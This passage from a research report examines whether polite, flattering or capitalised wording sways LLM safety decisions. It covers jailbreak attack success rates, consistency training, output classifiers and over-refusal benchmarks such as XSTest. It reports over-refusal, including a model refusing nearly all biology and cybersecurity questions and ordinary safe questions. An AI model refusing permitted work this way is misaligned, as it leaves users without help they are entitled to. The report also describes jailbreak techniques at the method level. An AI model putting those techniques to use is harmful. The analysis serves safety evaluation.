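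The attacker succeeded on about 97% of requests with the untrained models. The older method reduced this to about 12% for Qwen3 4B and 4% for Qwen3 8B, and the newer method reduced it to 0% and 1% respectively. It is uncertain how much better the newer method is, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives the older method an average defence rate of 87%, while the results section implies 95%. Zero successes in 100 requests is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and an attacker with more training might do better.

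The older method seriously damaged one model, gpt-oss-20b, which scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions after jailbreak training. The newer method preserved much more of the model's ability, but it takes more computing time because the model has to write new replies at every training step and the frozen copy has to score them.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) introduces two other ways of making a model consistent. One compares how the model distributes its attention over the plain and reworded prompts. The paper also applies consistency training to attacks in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply.

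The same training should work on tone, because a developer could easily make the pairs by automatically adding "please", flattery or capitals to thousands of plain requests. None of these experiments did this, and the method copies the model's decision on the plain request whether or not that decision is right. If the model wrongly refuses a plain question about killing weeds, consistency training will teach it to refuse the polite version too. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant details might start to ignore relevant ones, and tone is sometimes relevant.

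### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons before it replies could restate a request in plain terms and base its decision on that restatement. This would work much like a neutralising rewrite, except that the model would still have the original wording. Some reasoning models noticed flattery in this way in the 2026 persuasion experiment, but they still complied with about half of the persuasive requests, so noticing is not a dependable defence.

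The results for the untrained models in Han and colleagues' experiment support the same conclusion. Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning turned on, gave harmful replies to 38% of the fixed jailbreaks, compared with 32% for Qwen3 4B, which answered without a reasoning stage. Reasoning was far from enough on its own, though the comparison doesn't show that it made things worse, because the models also differ in size and training. A proper test would run one model with reasoning on and off, using the same requests in several tones. Reasoning also makes every reply slower and more expensive, including the great majority that raise no safety question.

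### Checking the reply

A separate program can check each finished reply and block harmful ones. If the program is given only the reply, the user's courtesy or capitals could affect the check only indirectly, through the reply's tone.

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 5% of harmful requests in neutral wording and 10% in polite wording, and the check blocks 90% of those replies in both cases. Users then receive harmful replies to 0.5% of the neutral requests and 1% of the polite ones. Polite wording still doubles the attacker's chances, but the gap shrinks from five percentage points to half a point.

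The check can block more harmless replies than harmful ones because harmless requests are so much more common. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, all in neutral wording, and the check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless replies. It stops four or five harmful replies and about 99 harmless ones. A developer can relax the check to block fewer harmless replies, but then more harmful replies get through.

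Leading developers now combine such checks with trained refusals. OpenAI describes its protections for GPT-6 Astra as refusals learned in training, separate safety classifiers, and later detection of abuse. Some of the classifiers it added for the earlier GPT-5.6 read the model's activations instead of its text. Wording might affect these classifiers more than it would a check on the reply, because activations reflect the whole prompt.

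Anthropic's Claude Fable models illustrate a drawback of cautious settings. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news report on independent tests of Claude Fable 5, says the model refused almost 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long computer-based tasks, it refused about 35% and handed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A safeguard that blocks nearly every question on a subject won't be very sensitive to tone, but only because it hardly distinguishes between requests.

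Anthropic reports fewer mistaken blocks for the later Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but more than for Claude Opus 5. It chose a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more skilled at cyberattacks, and it expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work.

### The cost in false refusals

Researchers began measuring false refusals systematically in 2023. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process or where to buy a can of coke. It also contains 200 unsafe questions made with small changes, such as replacing the Python process with a person. The unsafe questions are needed because a model that answers everything would score perfectly on the safe ones.

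| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Llama 2's developers dropped the original system prompt after criticism. Without a system prompt, Mistral 7B rarely refused safe questions, but it also answered very unsafe ones. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe questions, and most of its false refusals were to questions about the private details of fictional characters.

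These rates are out of date, but the paired design is still useful. XSTest includes only one wording of each question, so it shows whether an alarming word such as "kill" causes refusals but not whether courtesy prevents them. Writing every safe and unsafe question in several tones would test both.

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects false refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Kim and Kim trained base models, which had not yet learned to act as assistants, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They varied only the replies to the harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with AdvBench as the set of harmful requests.

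| Replies to harmful requests in training | Safe XSTest questions answered | AdvBench requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal phrase, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 2% |
| One of 15 refusal phrases, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 4% |

Removing the standard phrase nearly doubled the share of safe questions answered. It reduced safety only slightly, as compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on a second set. Varying the phrase helped about half as much as removing it. The thank-you, which has nothing to do with safety, was almost as bad as the refusal phrase, so repeating any fixed opening seems to cause much of the problem.

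Kim and Kim also looked at which words in a safe question most affected the model's uncertainty about how to begin its reply. For the model trained on reasons alone, these words carried the meaning of the question in 78 of 79 cases. For the model trained with the standard phrase, they did so in only seven cases, and in 48 they merely sounded risky. A model can easily learn to attach a stock refusal to particular words, but it needs to use more of the request when it has to give a reason.

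This makes reasons a promising way to reduce sensitivity to vocabulary, though the experiment didn't vary the user's tone. It also used small models and little training. Commercial models go through much more training, and later stages could weaken or reverse the effect.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish evidence that their models have become harder to jailbreak. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI credits new training techniques and says that it retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Retesting known attacks doesn't show that new wordings of them would fail. OpenAI has also trained the model to refuse more readily when OpenAI has flagged the user as high-risk, so the model could refuse one person's request and answer an identically worded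 one from someone else.

According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. Anthropic reports better results for Claude Opus 5, which handled single harmful requests well and had one of the lowest false-refusal rates of any recent model. Safety instructions in the system prompt on the claude.ai website further improved its handling of harmful requests, so a test through the API, the connection that software developers use, may not predict what happens on the website.

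Some safeguards wouldn't appear in a refusal rate. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement that it limits the model's effectiveness on requests to help build advanced language models. An ordinary test could count a deliberately less useful reply as compliance.

None of these results compares the same request in neutral, polite, capitalised and unhedged wording. An overall jailbreak score mixes many techniques, so it could improve a great deal while sensitivity to tone stayed the same. Developers already have the test requests and judge models needed for a direct comparison. They could publish how often the model's decision changes between two wordings, alongside how often it changes when the neutral wording is sent twice. If the decision changed for 8% of requests when the experimenter added "please" and for 6% when nothing changed, the wording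 would account for only about two percentage points. Separate figures for harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes would show whether a model had become more consistent or had just started refusing more.
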